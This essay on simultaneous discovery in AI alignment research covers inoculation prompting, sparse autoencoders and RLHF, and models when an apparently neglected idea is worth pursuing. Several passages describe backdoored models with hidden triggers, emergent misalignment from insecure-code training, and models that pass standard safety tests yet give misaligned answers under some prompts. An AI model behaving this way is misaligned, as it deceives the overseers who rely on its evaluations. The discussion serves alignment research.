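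Tan and colleagues also tested a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. They trained a model on 6,000 insecure programs with a trigger and 6,000 secure ones without it. An instruction that mentioned "an unusual token" prevented most of the misalignment, even without identifying the token. In a last experiment, GPT-4.1 named the owl as its favourite animal about 10 percent of the time before training and 25 percent of the time after training on lists of numbers generated by a copy with a preference for owls. Any instruction that mentioned owls prevented the increase, even one about hating them.

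Whether the groups made the same discovery depends on how finely we describe it. They had the same technique and nearly the same explanation for it, but their experiments hardly overlapped. Either group could still have published a useful paper after reading the other's.

### How independent were they?

According to the joint announcement, *Inoculation prompting*, the two groups learned about each other too late for it to make sense to merge their work, but early enough to agree on a name and coordinate their releases. The name came from Tan's group. Wichers and colleagues first posted their paper on 6 October, and the joint announcement followed within days. These dates are weak evidence of how close together the groups had the idea, because they chose to publish at the same time.

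If the groups had talked a few months earlier, they might have written one paper, and this multiple would now look like a singleton. Such mergers are probably easier in a small field where most people know each other. The groups were also unusually cooperative. In Hill and Stein's work, scientists hurry when they expect a rival, but the announcement credits everyone involved with caring more about impact than "personal accreditation".

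Neither group got the technique from the other, but much of it had already been published. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues published the original result on emergent misalignment. As a comparison, they trained a model on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes, and it did not become broadly misaligned. This was close to inoculation prompting, since the prompt asked for the insecure code.

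Daniel Tan and Niels Warncke co-wrote both that paper and the inoculation paper. Tan and colleagues retested the educational models and found that they still wrote insecure code. Telling them "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity" also brought back some of the misalignment, although the same sentence had no such effect on the original model. Inoculated models behaved similarly, so the educational prompt had probably acted as an inoculation.

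A second precursor was *preventative steering*, which Runjin Chen and colleagues published a few months after Betley's paper. They pushed a model's internal activity towards an unwanted trait during training, then stopped when they used the model. Replacing the push with a written instruction gives inoculation prompting. Henry Sleight worked on both preventative steering and the Wichers paper.

The two groups' listed institutions don't overlap. Tan's group did its work at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, while most of Wichers's coauthors came from Anthropic, its fellowship programme, or MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. But the groups had acquaintances in common. Owain Evans co-wrote both precursors and gave Tan's group feedback. Samuel Marks, one of Wichers's coauthors, also gave Tan's group feedback, though possibly after the groups had found each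 other.

Ariana Azarbal and colleagues published a similar technique that same month for reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores on its own attempts instead of from examples. They used different prompts when the model produced its attempts and when it learned from them. Azarbal, Victor Gillioz and Nevan Wichers co-wrote both that paper and Wichers's, so it is better to count the two papers as one line of work than to count Azarbal's as a third independent discovery.

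Tan's and Wichers's groups were therefore independent in roughly the way Darwin and Wallace were. Each group reached the idea without the other, after reading much of the same work. The discovery rate λ was probably high by the summer of 2025 for people who knew the precursors well, but this is weak evidence about λ for an idea without such precursors.

A second discovery can also check the first, but only if the two groups haven't overlooked the same problem. Both groups trained with an added instruction and tested without it. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that even an arbitrary fixed prompt can have some of the same effect, because the model learns to show a trait only when that prompt is present. This conditional learning can suppress wanted traits too. It can't fully explain the two groups' results, since both had tried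 irrelevant instructions and found that they worked much less well.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 models inoculated against emergent misalignment looked safe in standard tests but still gave misaligned answers under some harmless prompts. Tan's group had noticed something similar. Two groups had found inoculation effective, which was good evidence that it worked in tests like theirs but weaker evidence that it would make a model safe to use.

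### Sparse autoencoders

Two groups also published closely matching work on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, in the autumn of 2023. Many neurons in a language model respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. One explanation is that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern of activity across many of them. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate, simple network that tries to recover these patterns. It converts a list of activity levels, x, into a longer list, f, and then tries to rebuild x from f:

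f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Vf + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training sets the values of W, V, b and c, penalising errors in the rebuilt list x̂ and large or numerous nonzero entries in f. Most entries in f are therefore zero at any moment, and each entry tends to stand for something recognisable, such as Arabic text.

Hoagy Cunningham and coauthors posted their results in September, and Anthropic published its own about three weeks later. Cunningham's team studied the activity passed between layers in models with 6 and 24 layers. Anthropic studied neurons in a one-layer model, but trained its autoencoder on 8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 10 million for Cunningham's team. Both teams found entries that people could interpret. When Cunningham's team switched off an entry that responded to apostrophes, the model became less likely to predict an "s" next.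 Because the teams studied different parts of different models, their agreement is good evidence that the method finds real structure.

However, this case is weaker evidence of simultaneous discovery than inoculation prompting. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge had posted an interim report in December 2022 that used sparse autoencoders for the same purpose. Cunningham's team followed that report. Anthropic's approach was very similar, though it is unclear how directly the report inspired it. This is closer to two teams separately taking the next step after somebody had proposed the method, much as Zhang and Maynard both built on an earlier breakthrough about prime numbers.

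The case shows that a promising public proposal in alignment can attract at least two serious teams within a year. Publishing unfinished work doesn't necessarily prevent duplication, because readers can't see who else has decided to follow it up. By 2026, sparse autoencoders had become one of several interpretability tools, but they hadn't provided the complete account of a model's workings that some researchers had hoped for.

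### Old ideas under new names

Alignment researchers can also duplicate work from other fields because they haven't read it. In 2023 the researcher Stephen Casper accused safety researchers working on interpretability of reinventing and renaming existing ideas. He described a small community, closely connected by personal relationships and a single web forum, and said he had often heard people in it advise newcomers to start projects instead of reading the literature. He had recently helped write a survey of interpretability methods, and only four of its 21 subsections drew significantly on this community's work.

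Casper's strongest example is research on neurons that respond to several unrelated things. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues called these neurons "polysemantic" and used "superposition" for the way concepts share neurons. Other machine learning researchers had been studying much the same problem since 2012 under the name "entanglement", and a 2016 paper on word meanings had already used the terms "polysemous" and "superposition".

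Casper acknowledged that Olah's group seemed to know about the earlier research and later discussed it more thoroughly. If so, the group renamed a known idea rather than rediscovering it. The new name could still lead to duplicated work, because someone who searches for "superposition" may never find the papers on entanglement. Casper also pointed out that safety researchers had tried to make neurons easier to interpret by having those in the same layer compete. AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, had used a form of the same technique.

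Some of his other examples are looser. He argued that explaining how a network works is much like *program synthesis*, automatically writing a program with a given behaviour, which computer scientists have long known to be hard. He also considered detecting a deceptive AI system almost the same technical problem as detecting a *trojan*, a harmful behaviour planted in a model and activated by a hidden trigger.

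One commenter replied that calling the first of these "reinventing" was far too strong, since simple examples have often led scientists to theories that help with real problems. Another objected that deception depends on the reasoning behind an action, and that a deceptive system need not show the sharp change in behaviour that trojan detectors look for. These objections seem right. A field can learn from another that works on a similar problem, but its work doesn't duplicate a discovery unless somebody has already found the answer.

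A third commenter thought reframing and even reinventing ideas could be valuable but said little about why. One possible reason is that working out an idea independently can lead to a deeper understanding of it, though the field gets the full benefit only if the two groups eventually compare what they learned.

Others said they had seen the same problem in their own areas. One argued that a researcher who doesn't know the work of hundreds of people on the same question is unlikely to have an idea that all of them overlooked. This commenter had criticised an alignment framework for reasoning about causes. Asked where academics had already produced it, the commenter said that academics hadn't produced that framework but had answered the same question differently.

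Duplication of this kind, like the rediscovery of Mendel's laws, happens partly because researchers read little of one another's work. So an idea absent from alignment papers may have a large literature under another name.

### Would somebody else have used human feedback?

Another way to study the discovery rate is to ask how soon others would have developed an important technique if its developers had not. One example is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the first model is trained to give answers that the second scores highly. Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. Some critics thought this work had made AI more profitable and so brought dangerous systems closer. Christiano defended it in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), and wrote in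 the comments that RLHF was "definitely going to be done sooner or later".

Christiano estimated, in what he called a wild guess, that his work on RLHF and early language models in those years had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI perhaps a few days closer. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3 percent of four years is about four days.

He thought RLHF would have been developed anyway, because companies had more and more reason to make language models do what people wanted as the models improved. He credited John Schulman's team with building ChatGPT and expected Schulman would have developed RLHF or something equally good. He also thought cruder methods, such as training a model to imitate good answers, worked nearly as well at the time.

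But Christiano also recalled that before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to, and many in alignment, thought it was impractical to train AI on expensive human judgments. If so, λ was probably low at first and rose once language models made the technique obviously useful. This fits Clancy's view that visibly important ideas attract researchers. Someone who noticed in 2016 that few people were working on the idea could have been right to pursue it, even if it was almost certain to be discovered within ten years.

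Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed with Christiano in the comments. He argued that RLHF was almost the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that companies had been slow to adopt it. He put the gap between the two releases at a year and a half, but it was nearly two and a half years, which helps his argument. He said Anthropic was the only other capabilities-focused lab to set up its own RLHF system in that time, and many of its staff had come from OpenAI. He would have been more impressed if a team elsewhere that Christiano had not influenced had done the same.

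Independent discovery is hard to show once a technique is public. OpenAI and DeepMind researchers published their joint paper on human feedback in 2017, so any team that used the technique afterwards could have learned about it from them. The lack of an independent team by 2022 is therefore weak evidence about who else would have had the idea. It is better evidence that companies weren't in a hurry to use the technique, which counts against Christiano's claim that demand would soon have produced it.

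They also disagreed about how much RLHF had contributed to ChatGPT's success. Christiano gave more credit to the free and convenient chat interface. He estimated that not releasing ChatGPT at all would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks, while Habryka estimated eight to sixteen weeks. Neither could measure this, and Christiano was judging the effects of his own work.

If RLHF was coming anyway, developing it early did less harm and less good. Christiano answered that an early start let researchers move on to harder problems sooner. But he conceded that most of the follow-up work didn't succeed with models the size of GPT-3. He had expected some of it to work on models about a hundred times smaller than it turned out to need. Researchers therefore lost part of their head start while they waited for larger models, just as an early discovery may have to wait for an instrument.

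### Cases that nobody hears about

We know about these cases because somebody chose to write about them. They show that two alignment groups can develop the same technique within months of each other, but not how often this happens. Lists of famous multiples have the same limitation for science as a whole. Mergers and abandoned projects hide an unknown number of duplicates here too.

A better estimate would need a record of what people planned before they heard about each other's work. Fellowship programmes and funders already have this in their applications, which describe what people want to work on and when. If several programmes or funders compared the proposals they received in the same year, they could count how many people had planned the same project, including those who later merged their work or gave it up.

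## What multiples imply for an alignment idea nobody seems to work on

An alignment researcher who finds no work on an idea has to judge whether the idea is good and whether it is new. It may be new because it is worthless, or it may be good and only look new because the people working on it haven't published. Both judgments depend on the discovery rate λ, which seems to be a few percent a year for ordinary projects and much higher for obvious next steps.

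### Is the idea good?

Call an idea good if it would prove useful to somebody who worked on it competently. Let p be the chance that an idea is good, judged before looking for any work on it. Suppose people could have found the idea at any time in the past T years. They find and publish good ideas of this kind at a rate λ, and they publicly try bad ones at a rate β. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives

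P(good | no visible work) = p e^(−λT) / [p e^(−λT) + (1 − p) e^(−βT)]

For illustration, let p be 5 percent, T five years and β 2 percent a year. Nobody has measured any of these for alignment.

| λ | Chance that a good idea is still unpublished | Chance that this idea is good |
|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 86% | 4.8% |
| 10% a year | 61% | 3.4% |
| 100% a year | 0.7% | 0.04% |

A rate of 100 percent a year means the average wait is one year, not that somebody is certain to publish within a year.

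At the two lower rates, the idea is probably bad, but that was already likely before anyone looked for work on it, and five years without visible work hardly changes the estimate. The lack of work is strong evidence against the idea only at the highest rate.

The reason is easier to see with odds, the chance that the idea is good divided by the chance that it is bad. Finding no work multiplies the odds by e^(−(λ − β)T), so for a given T the effect depends only on how much faster people publish good ideas than bad ones. If both rates are 2 percent, finding no work is not evidence either way. If λ is only 1 percent because good ideas are harder to think of, and β stays at 2 percent, the chance that the idea is good rises slightly, to 5.2 percent.

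The length of time matters as much as the rate. If the idea became possible six months ago, the chance that it is good falls only from 5 percent to 3.1 percent, even with a λ of 100 percent.

A researcher usually won't know λ. If the three rates in the table seem equally likely for a good idea of this kind, the chance that the idea is good is 2.8 percent. If it is good, the chance that its λ is 100 percent is less than 1 in 200, because at that rate somebody would almost certainly have published it by now.

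### Work that is under way

Other people may already be working on the idea. If everyone takes w years to go from starting to publishing, anybody who will publish in the next w years has already started. The chance that somebody has started on a good idea is therefore 1 − e^(−λw), or roughly λw when λw is small. If w is six months, the chance is 1.5 percent at the lowest of the three rates, 5 percent at the middle one and 39 percent at the highest.

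These figures leave out people who will never publish, some of whom work at AI companies. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a post by a participant in the MATS training programme, collects accounts from current and former employees. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work isn't published. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said most of its research on extinction-level risks is published. A former policy researcher at the company said it was much harder to publish a problem without a solution. The post also cites a Financial Times report that Google DeepMind had imposed a six-month embargo on some "strategic" papers about generative AI.

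An embargo of that length would double a six-month window. If λ were 10 percent and all the likely finders worked under such a rule, the chance that somebody had already started would rise from 5 percent to nearly 10 percent. The post suggests that much of the work is unpublished simply because writing papers takes time, but an outsider can't see the work in either case.

The best way to find out whether anyone is working on the idea is to ask the few people most likely to be doing so. Employees of AI companies may not be free to answer, although one former OpenAI employee said that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally". A researcher can also post a short description of the project and see who replies. This risks giving the idea away, but that should matter less to someone who mainly wants the work done.

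*On closed-door AI safety research* warns of the opposite mistake, in which outsiders may neglect an obvious direction because they wrongly assume a company is already working on it. If everybody who notices the idea makes this assumption, λ will be low even though the idea is easy to think of. When an investor wrongly assumes that others have already bought an underpriced share, the profit is still there for the next investor, who therefore has a strong reason to check. Researchers have less reason to check, so their mistake can last longer.

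### Work that failed

Somebody may have tried the idea, failed and moved on without publishing. Suppose people try bad ideas at a rate of 10 percent a year but publish only a fifth of the attempts, which gives the 2 percent in the example. After five years, someone would have tried and failed at about a third of the bad ideas with no visible work.

Hearing about one failure can be more informative than finding no published work. Suppose a bad idea always fails, while a good one fails half the time on the first attempt because the team makes a mistake or its models are too small. News of a failure then halves the odds that the idea is good, while five years without visible work, at a λ of 10 percent, cuts them by only a third. The reason for the failure also matters, because if the model was too small, a larger one might change the result.

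To find such failures, a researcher can ask people who have worked on related problems what they tried and abandoned. *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* proposes a more systematic solution. Researchers would submit their plans before running an experiment, and a journal would agree to publish the results whatever they were.

If this worked, it would also change what we could infer from a lack of published work. In the example, people would then publicly try bad ideas at a rate of 10 percent a year. If λ were also 10 percent, finding no work on an idea would mean only that few people had tried it, and would no longer be a reason to think it was bad.

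### Work under another name

The idea may also be public already, in words that the researcher didn't search for. For example, Casper complained in *EIS V Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research* that "superposition" was largely an old problem called "entanglement". Suppose a search misses one in five published ideas for this reason. If the idea is good and the search finds nothing, the chance that somebody published it in the past five years is 3 percent at a λ of 3 percent, 11 percent at 10 percent and 97 percent at 100 percent.

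So when an idea is obvious, good and apparently untouched, by far the most likely explanation is that the search missed existing work. This conclusion is more useful than the 0.04 percent figure in the first table, which assumed that the search would find any published work. The researcher should keep searching before concluding that the idea is bad or that everyone else has missed it.

Surveys of the field help, and Shallow Review lists 18 other reviews, directories and maps of AI safety research, its funders or its organisations. But somebody who reads all of them may still miss a paper by a statistician who has never heard of alignment. AE Studio, the company that looks for neglected alignment ideas, has suggested finding them by analysing a very large collection of alignment writing. This method would also miss work outside that collection, and could pick out an idea as neglected because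 another field had already dealt with it.

A better check is to describe the problem without alignment vocabulary and ask people in neighbouring fields what they call it. If they already have an answer to it, the researcher has lost the chance to be first, but bringing that answer into alignment may still be very useful. Hearing about the Soviet work after one year of being stuck would have saved the mathematician Persi Diaconis another nineteen years.

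### What being first is worth

Even a good, new idea has little value, in the sense used in *Distinguishing the impact and value of an idea*, if somebody else would have published it a month later. Alignment ideas may also have a deadline, because a method for making powerful AI safe is of little use if it arrives after developers needed it.

Suppose the deadline is D years away and the researcher could publish today. The chance that nobody else would have published by time t is e^(−λt). Adding up this chance over every moment until the deadline gives the expected time gained:

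(1 − e^(−λD)) / λ

To allow for the chance that the idea is useless, we multiply by the probability that it is good. With a deadline of five years and the earlier figures, the results are:

| λ | Time gained if the idea is good | Time gained on average |
|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 4.6 years | 81 days |
| 10% a year | 3.9 years | 49 days |
| 100% a year | 1.0 year | 3.4 hours |

The 81 days are an average. About 95 ideas in 100 gain nothing, and the other five gain 4.6 years each. The average already accounts for rivals who have started, because λ includes their papers.

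Most ideas take time to work out, which reduces the gain. If the project takes m years, the expected time gained is (e^(−λm) − e^(−λD)) / λ. For a one-year project, the averages fall to 64 days, 37 days and a little over an hour.

At the highest rate, the gain is tiny mainly because the idea has been available for five years and is almost certainly bad. If the idea had only just become possible, the chance that it was good would still be 5 percent, and the average gain would be 18 days. A high λ is therefore a much better reason to drop an old idea than a new one.

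At the two lower rates, finding out whether the idea is good is more useful than counting its rivals exactly. Suppose a two-week experiment succeeds for 80 percent of good ideas and 10 percent of bad ones. A success would raise the chance that the idea is good from 4.8 percent to 29 percent, and a failure would lower it to about 1 percent. gabem's *ML Safety Research Advice* describes a mentor who worked this way, running the main experiment in a week or two and recruiting collaborators only after seeing a result.

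### Many attempts at neglected ideas

AE Studio argues that because nobody knows which approach will solve alignment, people should try many neglected ones. If each of n approaches has an independent chance q of being crucial, the chance that at least one of them is crucial is

1 − (1 − q)^n

If 100 approaches each have an independent 1 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 63 percent. With 1,000 approaches, it is over 99 percent. On its website, AE Studio still makes this case for trying many approaches and says that the field's talent and money are concentrated on a few agendas.

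AE Studio's argument holds up only if others would have been slow to publish the neglected approaches even if they were good. If each approach starts with a 1 percent chance and five years pass without visible work, the 63 percent falls to 62 percent at a λ of 3 percent, to 49 percent at 10 percent, and to below 1 percent at 100 percent.

The assumption of independence is harder to defend, and AE Studio says it made it for simplicity. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that no approach of this kind can work before the deadline, and that otherwise each has a 2 percent chance of being crucial. Each still has a 1 percent chance overall, but the chance that at least one of 100 is crucial drops to 43 percent, and no number of approaches can raise it above 50 percent. Choosing approaches that rely on different assumptions would help.

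The formula also gives the chance that the set contains a crucial approach, not the chance that anybody will find it. If each approach took one person a year to test, the 15 full-time staff that Shallow Review estimates would need almost seven years to test 100. In five years they could test 75, which would have a 53 percent chance of including a crucial one, even if we accept the assumption of independence. They would also have to recognise a crucial approach after a year's work on it.

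AE Studio's best evidence may be its guesses about why people have neglected particular ideas. It proposes, for example, studying how the brain produces empathy and similar traits, then building something comparable into AI. It speculates that alignment researchers confuse learning from neuroscience with assuming that advanced AI will work like a brain, and that people trained in mathematics and computer science see little recent cognitive science. If so, λ would be low whether or not the proposal is good, and the lack of work on it would be weak evidence against it. But these are guesses by a company that wants to pursue the idea, and others may have considered it and found it unpromising.

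AE Studio also surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, who generally didn't think existing research covered the range of plausible approaches well (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024, *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*). This is weak evidence that good ideas remain, since a researcher could think coverage is poor just because few people share their favourite idea.

Another result is more useful for estimating λ. Respondents were most excited about interpretability and about testing what models can do, and they predicted their colleagues' preferences accurately. If such agreement attracts rivals, as Hill and Stein expected, an idea in one of those two areas probably has a higher λ than an equally good one in an unpopular area. The survey is from 2024, but anyone can ask colleagues the same question now.

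### Looking further away

In *An Opinionated Guide to ML Research*, John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, warns that projects that start from an idea for improving existing work run a high risk of being scooped, because researchers around the world read the same literature and are likely to have similar ideas. He recommends that most people choose a specific goal, such as making something work for the first time, and look for ideas that serve it. Emerge Lab's *an unsolicited guide to good research* similarly advises against getting most of one's reading from social media, and notes that recommendations from language models can be too similar.

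A specific goal doesn't necessarily keep rivals away. Structural biologists racing to solve the same protein's structure, for example, have a very specific goal. A specific goal helps only if few others share it, or if those who do are likely to reach it by different routes.

Moving away from popular topics lowers λ, but it may also lower the chance that the idea is good. Suppose a researcher could finish either of two ideas today, both of which have only just become possible. One is close to recent work and has a λ of 100 percent, and the other is far from anything popular and has a λ of 3 percent. If they were good, the first would gain about a year and the second 4.6 years. If the first has a 30 percent chance of being good, the second needs at least a 6.4 percent chance to be the better choice, and many strange ideas would fall short of that.

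gabem advises aiming at what will matter in 6 to 12 months, on the grounds that "If you work on what's hot now, you're too late." This is a way to get a low λ without choosing a strange idea. Suppose a one-year project has a λ of 3 percent now, but a new model will make the idea obvious in a year and raise λ to 100 percent. With a deadline five years away, somebody who starts today gains about 11 months on average if the idea is good. Somebody who waits until the idea is obvious gains about four. The advantage is large, but only for a researcher who can predict which ideas are about to become obvious. gabem offers 6 to 12 months as a guess.

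### Duplicates as replications

One reply is that duplicating someone's work isn't a waste. The formula for time gained assigns no value to publishing second, which would be right only if the first paper were certainly correct and everyone understood it immediately.

Suppose a published alignment result has a 60 percent chance of being right, and an independent team would get the same result 80 percent of the time if it is right and 10 percent if it is wrong. If the team gets the same result, the chance that it is right rises to 92 percent. That added confidence could easily be worth more than a few months' lead on another idea.

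But teams that have the same idea at the same time often test it in the same way, as the inoculation prompting groups did. If a shared flaw would lead the second team to repeat a wrong result 60 percent of the time, its agreement raises the chance that the result is right only to 67 percent. A team deliberately replicating the work could look for such flaws and choose different tests. Scooped teams therefore needn't despair, since their work still has value as replication, but that value is a poor reason to ignore the risk of being scooped when starting a project.

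### Two contrasting ideas

Suppose a researcher can either try an easy variation on a prominent recent result, such as inoculation prompting with new instructions on the latest open model, or formulate a question that nobody has yet stated clearly. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows, was once such a question. Christiano and two colleagues wrote about it in 2021. On Clancy's view, the variation should have far more rivals, because anyone who has read the recent result can see why it might matter.

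The inputs in the top half of this table are again illustrative, and the deadline is still five years away.

| | Cheap variation | Unstated question |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being good, before any search | 30% | 3% |
| Time it has been within reach | 3 months | 5 years |
| λ | 200% a year | 3% a year |
| Rate at which people publicly try bad ones | 50% a year | 2% a year |
| Work needed | 2 months | 2 years |
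| Chance of being good, given no visible work | 23% | 2.9% |
| Time gained if good | 4.3 months | 2.7 years |
| Time gained on average | 30 days | 28 days |

The average gains are almost the same, but the unstated question takes twelve times as much work, so it is the better project only if success would be worth about thirteen times as much as success with a variation. That is quite possible, since a variation often improves a method slightly, while a good question can start a new line of research. If three months were enough to recognise and abandon nine in ten of the bad questions, the average time would fall from 24 months to under six, and success would need to be worth only three times as much.

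The projects also call for different checks. If the variation is good, there is a 28 percent chance that somebody who will publish within two months has already started, so the researcher should ask around first. For the unstated question, the equivalent figure is 6 percent over two years. The greater danger there is that a philosopher or statistician posed the question long ago in other words.

AI agents may already have made the variation much less attractive. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had teams of five agents look for training methods to reduce ten problems, including deception and sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users when they are wrong. They also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the problems. On all seven, the agents found a method that scored higher than the best human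 idea, after 6.4 hours on average. At about $4 an hour for each agent, that is roughly $130 in model usage per problem.

The comparison favoured the agents, since they could revise their methods after seeing scores and the humans could not. The agents' best score was also the highest of about 150, so luck probably raised it. But a researcher deciding whether to test a variation by hand competes with agents that can revise their methods. If such searches raised λ for the variation from 200 to 1,000 percent a year, its average gain would fall from 30 days to about six hours.

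Choosing an unusual method may not help either. When Chen and colleagues told agents to keep only methods that a language model judged sufficiently novel, the winning methods for two problems received higher novelty scores than the human ideas. The problems were easy to search because each had benchmarks, so the agents could tell within hours whether a method worked. Chen and colleagues contrast these problems with eliciting latent knowledge, where people may not notice a wrong answer.

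An unstated question has no benchmark, which protects it from this kind of search. Once someone states it, λ for the answer may jump, as it did for unclonable encryption when researchers gave the problem to a language model. The researcher might then do better to publish the question without an answer. If the whole project would take the researcher two years, but stating the question takes six months and others answer it within a year after that, the answer arrives at least six months sooner and the researcher does a quarter of the work. But this depends on other people noticing the question and being able to tell when they have answered it.
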